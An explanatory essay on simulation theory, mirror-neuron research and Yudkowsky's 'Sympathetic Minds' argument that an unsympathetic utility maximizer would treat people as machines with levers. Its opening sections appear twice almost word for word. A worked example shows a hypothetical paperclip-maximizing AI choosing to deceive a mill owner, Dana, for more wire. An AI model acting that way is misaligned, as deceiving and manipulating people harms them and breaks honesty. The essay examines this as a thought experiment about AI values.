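# Mirror neurons, simulation theory and Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds" argument about AI

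## Simulation theory and the discovery of mirror neurons

People predict one another's reactions all day, mostly without noticing. Someone who hears a manager insult a colleague expects the colleague to be angry, and may also have a fair idea whether the colleague will answer back or sulk. Philosophers and psychologists use the term mind-reading for the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. Since the 1980s they have debated two accounts of how it works. According to simulation theory, people understand others by using their own mental processes as a model of the other person's. According to the rival account, theory-theory, people apply learned or innate general knowledge about how minds work. The debate extended to neuroscience in the 1990s, when a group in Parma, Italy, found mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal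 performs an action and when it observes another performing the same action. In January 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on both simulation theory and mirror neurons in an argument about artificial minds.

### Two accounts of the same prediction

According to theory-theory, the person who foresees the colleague's anger knows some rules, though perhaps not in a form they could recite. For example, people who think someone has belittled them in public tend to get angry, and angry people tend to retaliate unless they fear the consequences. The observer notices that the colleague heard the remark and took it badly, applies the rules, and infers anger as an unseen cause, much as a physicist infers an electron. The observer doesn't need to feel anything to do this. Some theory-theorists think children develop these rules roughly as scientists develop theories, and others think the rules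 mature as part of an innate module, but the prediction works the same way in both versions.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the alternative in 1986. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, did much to make it prominent. On their view, the observer imagines being the colleague, pretends to have the colleague's beliefs and desires (a year's work on the project, a wish for the manager's respect), and lets their own emotional and decision-making processes run on those inputs. This produces something like anger, and perhaps an urge to answer back, without the observer needing a rule about anger. The process runs "off-line", cut off from action, so the observer doesn't act on the urge. The observer then attributes the result to the colleague.

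The psychologist Rebecca Saxe rejects simulation theory, but her paper *Against simulation* (2005) gives a helpful analogy for it. Suppose you want to know where an inner tube will land when it shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. You can reason from a theory of motion, or you can send a miniature tube down a scale model and see where it lands. Simulation theorists think everyone already has a scale model of other people's minds.

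The two accounts predict the same answer in easy cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about two travellers who reached the airport 30 minutes late for their flights. One learned that his flight had left on time, and the other learned that his had been delayed and had left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96% chose the second man. They may have imagined themselves in each man's place, or they may have known a rule about near misses. Researchers have mostly looked at people's mistakes to distinguish between the accounts.

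### Evidence from mistakes

If I use my own mind as a model of yours, my predictions about you will reflect anything about myself that I forget to adjust for. Both adults and children do credit others with knowledge that only they themselves have, an error called the curse of knowledge, and Saxe grants that simulation theory explains it easily. People make similar mistakes about preferences. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and then how many of their fellow students would agree to do it. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) reports that those who had agreed estimated 60%, while those who had refused estimated 27%.

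A theory-theorist can accommodate this by adding a rule that other people mostly think as I do. Short and Riggs answer that simulation doesn't need this rule, because a simulation starts from the simulator's own state by default. This seems to me to make simulation the simpler explanation, but it doesn't refute theory-theory.

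## Simulation theory and the discovery of mirror neurons

People constantly predict how others will feel and act, mostly without noticing. Someone who hears a manager insult a colleague expects the colleague to be angry, and may also have a fair idea whether the colleague will answer back or sulk. Philosophers and psychologists call this ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and so explain or predict what they do, mind-reading. Since the 1980s they have argued over two accounts of how it works. Simulation theory holds that people understand others by using their own mental processes as a model of the other person's. Its rival, theory-theory, holds that people apply learned or innate general knowledge about how minds work. The argument moved into neuroscience in the 1990s, when a group in Parma, Italy, found mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action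 and when it observes another performing the same action. In January 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on both simulation theory and mirror neurons for an argument about artificial minds.

### Two accounts of the same prediction

According to theory-theory, the person who foresees the colleague's anger uses rules they may not be able to state. For example, people who think someone has belittled them in public tend to get angry, and angry people tend to retaliate unless they fear the consequences. The observer notices that the colleague heard the remark and took it badly, applies the rules, and infers anger as an unseen cause, much as a physicist infers an electron. The observer doesn't need to feel anything to do this. Some theory-theorists think children build up these rules roughly as scientists do, and others think the rules mature as part of an innate module, but the prediction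 works the same way in both versions.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the alternative in 1986. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, did much to make it prominent. On their view, the observer imagines being the colleague. The observer pretends to have the colleague's beliefs and desires (a year's work on the project, a wish for the manager's respect) and lets their own emotional and decision-making processes respond. The result is something like anger, and perhaps an urge to answer back. The observer attributes this result to the colleague but doesn't act on the urge, because the process runs "off-line", disconnected from action. The observer doesn't need a rule about anger, because their own mind can produce it.

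The psychologist Rebecca Saxe rejects simulation theory, but her paper *Against simulation* (2005) gives a helpful analogy for it. Someone who wants to know where an inner tube will land when it shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide can reason from a theory of motion, or send a miniature tube down a scale model and look. Simulation theorists think that everyone already has a working model of other people's minds.

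In easy cases the two accounts predict the same answer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about two travellers who reached the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learned that his flight had left on time, the other that his had left late, only five minutes earlier. Asked who was more upset, 96% chose the second man. They may have imagined themselves in each man's place, or applied a rule about near misses. To separate the accounts, researchers have mostly studied people's mistakes.

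### Evidence from mistakes

If observers use their own minds as the model, anything they forget to adjust for will carry over into their predictions. Adults and children credit others with knowledge that only they have, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge, and Saxe grants that simulation theory explains it easily. People make a similar error with preferences. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and then how many of their fellow students would agree to do it. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) reports that those who had said yes put the figure at 60%, and those who had refused put it at 27%.

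A theory-theorist can account for this by adding a rule that other people mostly think as I do. Short and Riggs answer that simulation needs no such rule, because a simulation starts from the simulator's own state by default. That makes simulation the simpler explanation, but it doesn't rule out theory-theory.

Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described a patient, N.K., with damage to the insula and neighbouring structures. N.K. had trouble recognizing disgust in faces and voices, and also reported feeling less disgust than other people do. If recognizing disgust uses the same brain systems that produce it, one injury should impair both, while general knowledge about disgust might well survive. But one injury can also disable two separate systems that lie close together, so the pairing is only suggestive.

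The main case against simulation is the "argument from error", which the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols introduced and Saxe developed. It is based on the pattern of people's mistakes. Someone who makes predictions with a scale-model waterslide will make errors that should scatter around the right answer, while someone who uses a false theory will err in one direction. Many people predict that the inner tube will keep curving after it leaves the slide, and almost nobody predicts that it will curve the other way. Saxe argues that people's mistakes about minds also lean in one direction.

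One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, under cover, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most of the children answer "red" and none says "yellow". A child who simulated the adult would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say "green". Saxe can find no simulation that would produce the answer "red", but a crude rule that ignorant people get things wrong would.

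She takes another case from adults. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how much responsibility they bore for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but predicted that their spouse would claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples predicted an even stronger bias. The predictions follow people's beliefs about self-serving spouses rather than how they themselves answered the same question.

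Simulationists usually reply that the simulation process works correctly but was given the wrong inputs. That explains the curse of knowledge, but it doesn't obviously explain why a child would answer "red". Heal replied by narrowing the theory to intelligible steps from one thought to another, so that failures to predict other people's irrationality don't count against it. Stich and Nichols disputed her version in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, but according to Saxe they later moved partway towards it, proposing that simulation handles the kinds of mind-reading people are good at. Saxe disagrees even with this, since a rough theory can also be right most of the time.

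Short and Riggs published a fuller defence only in 2016. They argue that people leave biases out of their simulations because they don't feel the pressure of the situation. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants went on to give the strongest electric shock, believing it was real, while 14 Yale students who read a description expected at most 3% to do so. The students were calm and had no experimenter standing over them. This explanation is plausible for Milgram's experiment. Short and Riggs also apply it to overly cynical predictions, but the married couples are harder to explain this way, because leaving out a bias should make a prediction too generous.

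By 2008 many researchers had settled on a hybrid of theory and simulation. Saxe allows for one in which the observer uses a theory of mind to choose which pretend beliefs to simulate with, then relies partly on some capacity for simulation. She argues against the pure version of simulation theory, in which one mind simply resonates with another. Enthusiasm for that version came largely from research on monkeys.

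### The Parma recordings

The Parma group was studying area F5, a part of the macaque's premotor cortex that helps control hand and mouth movements. They could record one neuron at a time with a fine electrode, and they already knew that many F5 neurons fire during particular acts, such as grasping or tearing. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons*, they made the discovery unexpectedly, before a formal experiment had begun. When Vittorio Gallese picked up some objects to show them to a monkey, neurons that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again.

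Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues reported the finding in *Understanding motor events* (1992). The neurons responded to sights such as an experimenter placing food on a table, picking it up, or taking it from another person's hand. Kilner and Lemon (2013) report in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* that 18 of the 184 neurons recorded, or 9.8%, were mirror neurons.

Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues recorded 532 neurons in two macaques for the larger study, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996), which also gave the cells their name. They found 92, about 17%, that fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched an experimenter act. The cells did not respond to the sight of a face or of a raisin on a tray. The hand had to act on the object, and the response was weak or absent when an experimenter mimed a grasp without an object or grasped food with pliers. More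 than half of the cells (51) responded to the sight of only one kind of action.

"The same action" covers a range of cases, and Gallese and colleagues sorted the 92 cells by how closely the two sides matched:

| Match between seen and performed action | Neurons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: same action, done in the same way (e.g. the same grip) | 29 | 31.5% |
| Broad: related actions, but not identical | 56 | 60.9% |
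| No clear relation | 7 | 7.6% |

Under a third of the mirror neurons fit the textbook description of a cell that fires for one specific movement, whoever makes it. A typical broadly matching cell fired when the monkey itself performed one action, such as grasping, and when it saw any of two or more different actions.

The group also tested more mundane explanations. All 14 cells that they tested in darkness still fired when the monkey grasped, so the cells weren't firing only because it could see its hand. While the monkey watched an action, electrodes over its hand and mouth muscles detected no activity, and none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex responded, suggesting that it wasn't making tiny movements. Nor did the monkey seem to be preparing to grab the food, since the cells stopped firing as the food moved towards it, when preparation would have been most useful.

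In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) describe a later experiment in which a monkey watched an experimenter reach behind a screen. Of 37 mirror neurons, 19 fired even though the monkey couldn't see the hand close on the object. The cells still responded differently to real and mimed reaches. This suggests that they can respond to what the monkey has reason to think is happening, and not only to what it sees.

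### From a grasp to a theory of mind-reading

In 1998 Gallese and Goldman joined the two lines of work. When a monkey grasps a raisin, its mirror neurons fire as part of a plan to grasp. The same cells fire when it watches an experimenter grasp a raisin, so Gallese and Goldman infer that the same plan is present. The monkey can see who is acting, so it "tags" the plan as the experimenter's, and inhibition keeps the plan from reaching the monkey's muscles. On this account, the monkey runs a copy of someone else's state off-line and attributes it to that person, which is very close to what simulation theory describes. However, the monkey works back from an act to the plan behind it, whereas the observer in the insulted colleague example works forward from a state of mind to a prediction.

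Gallese and Goldman also cited evidence from people. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes muscles twitch. In 1995, Luciano Fadiga and colleagues found that the twitch is larger while a person watches someone grasp an object, but only in the muscles the watcher would use for the same grasp. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain compulsively copy gestures they see. Gallese and Goldman suggested that everyone forms the plan to copy and that these patients have lost the ability to suppress it.

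Gallese and Goldman conclude that simulation theory predicts this kind of matching and theory-theory doesn't, because a person could reason about a grasp without rehearsing one. This supports simulation theory but doesn't rule out theory-theory, which is also compatible with the matching. In the tagging step, Gallese and Goldman also assume that the monkey already knows by sight which action the other is performing, and if so, it isn't clear what mirror neurons contribute to recognizing it. The 1996 paper notes that another region, the superior temporal sulcus, contains neurons that respond to much the same actions and ignore miming, but play no part in movement. Recognition might happen there and then lead to the mirror response. The psychologist Gergely Csibra questioned this use of mirror neurons as evidence for simulation in *Mirror neurons and action observation. Is simulation involved?*

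Gallese and Goldman called mirror neurons a primitive version of simulation, or possibly an evolutionary precursor. They said that the monkey works back from a movement only to a motor plan, not to a more distant goal or a belief, which is far short of ordinary mind-reading. Suppose the insulted colleague grasps a coffee cup. The observer's brain could simulate the same grasp whether the colleague wanted a drink or was about to throw the cup. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod objected in 2005 that when two intentions produce the same movement, copying the movement can't distinguish between them. Recordings from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, linked mirror neurons somewhat more closely to intentions. Across two studies that Kilner and Lemon review, about half of the mirror neurons there fired more when an experimenter grasped something to eat it than when the experimenter grasped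 it to put it in a container.

Beliefs are harder still. Saxe suggested that researchers run a test based on the hidden-grasp experiment. The experimenter sees an apple on the table, a screen blocks his view, and someone removes the apple while only the monkey is watching. The experimenter then reaches for it. If mirror neurons track his reason for reaching, they should fire even though the monkey knows there is nothing to grasp. Saxe also pointed to brain imaging in which stories about a character's beliefs engaged regions such as the temporo-parietal junction, outside the areas researchers identify with the human mirror system.

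The 1996 recordings provide no direct evidence about feelings. The experimenters threatened the monkeys and showed them unpleasant objects, and the mirror neurons did not respond to these emotional gestures. Psychologists also distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Someone who works out from a rule that the colleague must be furious has only cognitive empathy. Simulation could produce both at once if running one's own anger machinery involves getting a little angry, and N.K.'s disgust is the sort of evidence that would support this. Even then, a person who shares someone else's distress may leave the room instead of helping.

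Despite these limits, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted in 2000 that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology. By 2008, when Jacob published *Mirror Neurons and Human Social Cognition*, researchers had credited them with a role in imitation, mind-reading and language, but Kilner and Lemon still listed the neurons' function as an unsolved question in 2013.

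## What "Sympathetic Minds" argues

Yudkowsky posted *Sympathetic Minds* on 19 January 2009. He began with mirror neurons, and his example was a cell that fires when you hold up a finger or see someone else hold one up. That was already a loose description, since the Parma cells responded to hands acting on objects. But only one of the argument's four steps uses mirror neurons at all:

1. A human brain is too complex for people to predict from a theory. They manage it only by making a similar brain, their own, behave in a similar way. *(Needs simulation theory, in a strong form, but not mirror neurons.)*
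2. Evolution added reinforcement to this prediction, so that another person's pleasure or pain became pleasant or painful to the observer. This happened through kinship and reciprocity, because the machinery for mirroring others already existed. *(Yudkowsky relies on mirror neurons here, though any machinery that handles both one's own feelings and other people's would do.)*
3. An AI can build a separate model of a human without altering its own state. *(A claim about computers, which needs neither.)*
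4. An expected utility maximizer therefore needs neither empathy nor sympathy, and treats people as machines with levers. *(Follows from step 3 and from what the agent values.)*

Yudkowsky calls the prediction in step 1 "empathy", whether or not the person doing it cares about the other. Step 2 adds "sympathy", which means being pleased or pained by what another feels, in a way that motivates action. In a later LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader called byrnema had learned the words almost the other way round, with empathy as feeling what another feels and sympathy as knowing it and caring. The psychologists' term "cognitive empathy" doesn't exactly match Yudkowsky's "empathy" either, because it can come from a rule, while his requires simulation.

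### Predicting a mind with a mind

Yudkowsky explained the first step, which he called empathic inference, in an earlier post, *Humans in Funny Suits*. That post is largely about science fiction, where aliens tend to think like modern English-speaking people, however strange their bodies. He traces this habit to the way people predict one another. The only minds our ancestors had to model in detail worked much like their own, so they could put themselves in the other's place and see what they would do. This is Yudkowsky's version of simulation theory, in which you impose a "shadow" of the other person's anger on your own brain without having to understand how the brain works.

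Yudkowsky's evidence is that people can't build a brain, or even write a program that predicts other people as well as they can. He reasons that they could if they understood minds in a general way. This isn't decisive, because people also speak grammatically without being able to write down the grammar, and a theory-theorist can say that knowledge of minds is tacit in the same way. Yudkowsky also says that simulation is the only method open to humans, which is a stronger claim than the hybrid accounts make.

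The method works only on minds like one's own, and much of *Humans in Funny Suits* warns about this limit. You can't reconfigure your visual cortex to see as a creature from a universe with four spatial dimensions would, and you can't feel an emotion that humans don't have. An alien with no sense of humour might watch the Marx Brothers without understanding what was happening, and funnier jokes wouldn't help. The students in the "REPENT" experiment made a small version of the mistake of assuming that other minds work like their own. Yudkowsky's larger example is natural selection, which builds complex machines but has no emotions. Biologists have worked since the 1960s to stop imagining it as a person, and he thinks people make the same error about AI. A reader who tries to imagine being a paperclip maximizer, for instance, will probably imagine a human who is very fond of paperclips.

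### From prediction to caring

Predicting someone's pain doesn't by itself give you a reason to relieve it. Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy started with a mother's love for her children, or love between siblings. A mother who smiles when her child smiles and winces when it winces will help it in many more situations than one who only has separate urges to feed it and keep it alive. In the ancestral environment, what a child wanted usually had something to do with its survival and later reproduction. Reciprocity then extended sympathy to allies. Vampire bats donate blood to one another, which an animal could do with only a specific urge to feed its friends. But an animal that shares its friends' pleasures and pains will do them more kinds of favours, and can expect more in return.

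Yudkowsky argues that it was a short step for evolution from empathy to sympathy because the mirroring machinery already existed. He says the alternative, an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want with no shared feeling, would have required a whole definition of "wanting". He tentatively adds that human sympathy seems to be on by default, and that people switch it off for enemies.

Yudkowsky offers no experiments for any of this, and the Parma recordings are poor support because the monkeys' mirror neurons didn't respond to emotional gestures. The patient N.K., who had trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in others, is better evidence. Even so, the step from simulating another person's pain to sympathizing with them may not be as short as he suggests. If simulation runs off-line, something has to connect the simulated pain to the observer's own motives, and Yudkowsky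 doesn't explain what.

### What an AI could do instead

Step 1 doesn't rule out step 3 because, Yudkowsky argues, only humans need a similar brain to predict a brain. They can't rewire themselves quickly and don't live long enough to work out a theory of the brain from scratch. A person in a dark room can't temporarily use their visual cortex for hearing, but a computer program can shut down vision, use the computing power for sound, and reload the old program later. In the same way, an AI could create a separate "mind-instance" to simulate a human, perhaps with different algorithms from its own. In Saxe's waterslide analogy, the AI would build a scale model, whereas a human has to serve as the model. The AI's model might include a great deal of distress, but the AI itself would only be holding information about that distress.

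The AI would still have to find a good model. Yudkowsky treats such a model as a hypothesis like any other, "just a little bigger", which presupposes a very capable AI. But step 3 would be no weaker if simulation theory turned out to be wrong. If people already predict one another from general knowledge, an AI presumably could too.

Step 4 concerns a particular kind of agent. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by one fixed measure. For each action *a*, it multiplies the value *U* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

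EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom with the first description, in 2003. In another article of the same name, Yudkowsky describes a maximizer that also values how long each paperclip lasts, and points out that it wouldn't change its own goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. For the same reason, it wouldn't give itself sympathy.

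In "Sympathetic Minds", the paperclip maximizer isn't yet strong enough to get its way by force, so it has to deal with people. It predicts their reactions and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it, which might include displaying a smile. Yudkowsky compares a person, as the maximizer sees them, to a woodsaw with levers on it. Some levers produce coins and others might fire a bullet, and the maximizer has to pull them in the right order. He rejects hatred as a comparison, presumably because hating someone means relating to them as a person, which nobody does with a saw.

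### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, an AI needs wire from a mill owner called Dana. It can help her repair the mill, which raises her welfare by 50 points and has a 90% chance of getting the AI enough wire for 1,000 paperclips. Or it can try to trick her into handing over her whole stock, enough for 2,000. The trick has a 60% chance of working, and if it works, her welfare falls by 100 points. If she sees through it, her welfare doesn't change and the AI gets no wire.

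One agent is a paperclip maximizer. The other, a sympathetic agent, values paperclips too, but adds five times Dana's welfare.

| | Help Dana | Deceive Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected paperclips | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200 |
| Expected change in Dana's welfare | +50 | 0.6 × (−100) = −60 |
| Paperclip maximizer's total | 900 | **1,200** |
| Sympathetic agent's total | 900 + 5 × 50 = **1,150** | 1,200 − 5 × 60 = 900 |

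The paperclip maximizer deceives Dana and the sympathetic agent helps her, although both make the same predictions about her. Her welfare can affect the maximizer's choice, but only through its effect on paperclips. If ruining her would close the mill and leave the maximizer with 600 fewer paperclips later, a successful trick would yield only 1,400. The expected total for deceiving her would fall to 840, so the maximizer would help her. byrnema asked whether people are "sympathetic" to a crop when they protect it from harm. By Yudkowsky's definition, they aren't if they only want the harvest, and the maximizer's interest in Dana is of the same kind.

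The sympathetic agent's kindness has limits too. If it gave Dana's welfare a weight below about 2.7, it would also deceive her.

Both agents maximize expected utility, so the mathematics doesn't rule out caring about people. The paperclip maximizer is callous because of what it values. The second agent is sympathetic only in a limited sense, since it might feel nothing when Dana smiles. Yudkowsky says explicitly that human sympathy doesn't work through a term for someone else's desires. People instead feel what the other person feels and seek out similar states.

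### How far the claim reaches

"Sympathetic Minds" argues, according to the summary in the later LessWrong discussion, that human-style sympathy wouldn't be expected to arise in an "arbitrary" expected utility maximizer. The claim is about minds that nobody has designed to care. Yudkowsky allows that a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have evolved sympathy, since something like mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again.

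Yudkowsky accepts that unsympathetic aliens might still trade with humans and keep treaties for fear of reprisal. In the comments, Julian Morrison argued that such aliens could have a code of honour, but that a maximizer would betray its partners as soon as it could. Yudkowsky answered that even paperclip maximizers might cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They might cooperate, without liking each other, if they believed that their partner could predict their decision.

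Yudkowsky doesn't say it's impossible to build an AI that cares. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the same period, he calls Friendly AI (his term for an AI that is reliably good for people) technically difficult and says it needs extraordinary effort.

This leaves a gap between the argument and any actual AI, because developers don't pick minds at random. According to LessWrong's current entry on the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky later explained that he had always meant an AI that people gave some other goal, but that ended up with the goal of making paperclips. Whether that is likely depends on how people train AI systems, and "Sympathetic Minds" has no account of training.

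### Happiness, sociopaths and friendliness

Yudkowsky wrote that happiness is part of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, so a paperclip maximizer, which maximizes expected utility instead, wouldn't feel happy even about paperclips. One commenter objected that under the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's model of intelligent systems, reward and expected utility become much the same thing, and the remaining differences between the two designs are superficial.

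Happiness and utility differ under at least one definition. In *A definition of happiness for reinforcement learning agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define happiness as the difference between the value of what an agent gets and the value it expected. By this definition, an agent that correctly foresaw a million paperclips would feel no happiness when they arrived, however high its utility. But step 4 holds even if the commenter is right, because a maximizer that took pleasure in every paperclip would still have no reason to take pleasure in Dana's smile.

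Mike Blume asked whether Yudkowsky had simply described a human sociopath. Yudkowsky replied that the hypothesis would be that sociopaths have empathy but not sympathy. On that view, a sociopath still uses their own brain to predict people, which a paperclip maximizer needn't do, and the two are alike only in not caring about people. The comparison would then support the argument, because it would show that even a human brain can predict people without caring about them. Brain imaging could help test whether real psychopaths fit this description.

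Ordinary people, too, sometimes imagine what someone else is feeling without sympathizing. A reader of Steven Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) described coming from behind to win a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay, and chuckling at it. In *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind*, a LessWrong writer reports that imagining other people's situations from the inside usually brings on disgust or disappointment. These are only anecdotes, though most people will recognize the first.

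A reader called Latanius asked whether an AI would count as sympathetic if its utility function were coupled to ours. Yudkowsky answered that human sympathy is one way of being friendly, but neither the only way nor the most reliable. He said an AI's sympathy would have to be exactly the right kind, aimed at creatures that work very differently from the AI. Rather than artificial sympathy, he preferred an AI that optimizes for what humanity would want on fuller reflection. For an AI without feelings of its own, he said, "you just write a utility function". This is harder than "just" suggests, since *What I Think, If Not Why* says that English phrases such as "make people happy" can't specify a Friendly AI's values.

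### Could a selfish learner acquire sympathy?

A more serious challenge came from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), published by the AI company Conjecture, argues that a purely selfish learner could come to care about others by accident.

The brain receives only a few basic kinds of reward and punishment, such as food and pain, but it has to judge an enormous range of situations, including imagined ones. So it learns a reward model, which estimates how rewarding a situation will be from its similarity to past ones. It also learns a world model, its internal picture of how things are. An efficient world model will use much the same representation for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", because separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the storage and data. The reward model has learned that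 the first situation is bad, so it rates the second as bad too because the two look similar.

Millidge calls this "proto-empathy", which in Yudkowsky's vocabulary is a rudimentary sympathy. It would supply the missing connection in step 2 without evolution having to select for it directly. Mirror neurons would also be unremarkable, because they would just represent an action regardless of who performs it, much as the visual system recognizes an object wherever it appears. Millidge cites findings that fit this account. For example, people empathize more with species closer to them in evolution, and rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. But those findings also fit the view that evolution selected for sympathy directly, so they aren't enough to choose between the two.

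Millidge's argument assumes that the agent has to learn from experience what is rewarding. He exempts classical utility maximizers such as AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, because they can look up the value of any imagined situation and so have nothing to generalize. AIXI would understand people extremely well but have no empathy for them. Millidge and Yudkowsky therefore agree about the case Yudkowsky described.

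The agent's representation of itself must also be close to its representation of humans. Millidge thinks training on human text might help, but an AI with no body, spread across a data centre, might have very different experiences from ours. The AI's rewards matter too. If it were rewarded only for making paperclips, the closest human equivalent would be making paperclips. The spillover might then benefit other paperclip makers but not Dana.

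Finally, the mistake has to last, and Byrnes argues that it wouldn't. In the comments on Millidge's post, he imagined a brain that gets rewarded for eating chocolate. At first, its reward model might also predict a reward when it sees someone else eat chocolate, but no reward comes, and the model learns from the error. If it starts by predicting a reward of 0.4 and halves the error each time, its prediction falls to about 0.01 after five corrections. *Against empathy-by-default* makes the same point with foods that look alike. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta, but only until they taste it. Byrnes accepts that thoughts about one's own happiness and someone else's will keep sharing some neurons. He therefore expects people to simulate others by default, but not to care about them by default.

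Adults do care about others, so Byrnes thinks something must keep supplying a real reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that makes a friend's apparent pleasure rewarding and an enemy's unpleasant. The circuit also responds to the thought of a friend's suffering, so looking away doesn't automatically end the discomfort. It is hypothetical, but it would explain why sympathy outlasts the learning process and why people can stop feeling it for enemies.

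Millidge conceded much of this. He suggested that the brain might turn an initial empathic response into a real reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend, which is close to Byrnes's view. He also agreed that strong optimization would probably eliminate the effect, and saw it as a starting point that designers could deliberately strengthen. Byrnes's argument seems stronger for a learner that keeps learning and whose rewards never depend on anyone else's welfare. But his objection assumes that the mistake gets corrected. An AI could keep making it if nothing in training had penalized it and the AI stopped learning afterward.

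## What brain recordings now show about mirror neurons and empathy

When Yudkowsky wrote "Sympathetic Minds", the direct evidence for mirror neurons came from monkeys. Brain scans suggested that people had something similar, but a scan averages over many thousands of cells and can't show whether the same cells respond both to doing an action and to seeing it done. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in people, which can show this. In 2026, two groups published more detailed recordings from volunteers with paralysis who have electrodes in their brains for research on controlling devices by thought.

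### Recordings from people

Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026) describes Jacob Gusman and colleagues' main experiment, which involved two people who can't move their arms or legs. The participants watched animations in which a human hand, a humanlike robot hand, a three-pronged claw or a cube performed a simple grip. Their motor cortex responded most strongly to the human hand, and the response shrank gradually as the gripper looked less human. Fewer neurons fired, and individual neurons fired more slowly. But when the participants tried to make the grip themselves while watching, activity was about the same for all four grippers, probably because trying to move activates the motor cortex much more strongly than watching does.

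The group also showed animations of hands reduced to patterns of dots, some too sparse to recognize easily. Partway through one session, a participant said, "Oh, I figured it out," having realized that the dots were a hand. From then on, his motor cortex responded more strongly to them. The response therefore depended partly on what he thought he was seeing, though the evidence comes from one person in an exploratory session.

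Gusman concludes that this activity belongs to a network sensitive to human likeness, not to specialized mirror neurons. The gradation alone doesn't establish this, since a specialized cell could also respond by degrees. The same gradation also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements*, Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2021) found that two premotor areas in monkeys responded to living and non-living movement in largely the same way.

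In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) studied two other people with paralysis. They compared the motor cortex with the superior parietal lobule, an area further back that links what a person sees to what they plan to do. The participants either intended to lift, slide or rotate something with one hand, or watched a video of the action. The researchers used a decoder, a program that learns to identify actions from neural activity. They trained it on intended actions and tested it on watched ones, then did the reverse. Random guessing among the three actions would be right about 33% of the time.

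| | Motor cortex | Superior parietal lobule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units that responded to intended actions | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Units that responded to watched actions | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Peak accuracy, trained on intending and tested on watching | 48.6% | 81.9% |
| Peak accuracy, trained on watching and tested on intending | 63.9% | 93.0% |

(A "unit" is a single neuron or a few that the electrode can't tell apart.)

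The parietal area encoded an action in much the same way whether the participant intended it or watched it. Few units in the motor cortex responded to watching, although the faint activity there partly resembled the pattern for intending. This doesn't directly challenge the Parma findings, because the electrodes weren't in the human counterpart of F5, and the 1996 study had found no response to watching in the monkeys' primary motor cortex. But later monkey studies did find one, and Bougou and colleagues say their result contrasts with those studies.

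In a further experiment, one participant was told to intend an action while a video showed either the same action or a different one. When he could ignore the video, the decoder couldn't identify the watched action from any of the recorded areas. When he had to report afterwards what the video had shown, the decoder could identify it from the parietal area with 52.9% accuracy, against 25% for guessing among four possibilities. He saw the same kind of video both times. In this area, at least, mirroring depends on whether the other person's action matters to what the observer is doing, and isn't a reflex triggered whenever someone else moves.

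### What a match across a population means

The Parma group tested cells one at a time and asked whether each responded to the same action in both conditions. Researchers can also ask whether the pattern of activity across many cells carries the same information in both. The two can come apart, as in this example with invented firing rates for two cells:

| | Doing: pinch | Doing: fist | Watching: pinch | Watching: fist |
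| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Cell B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

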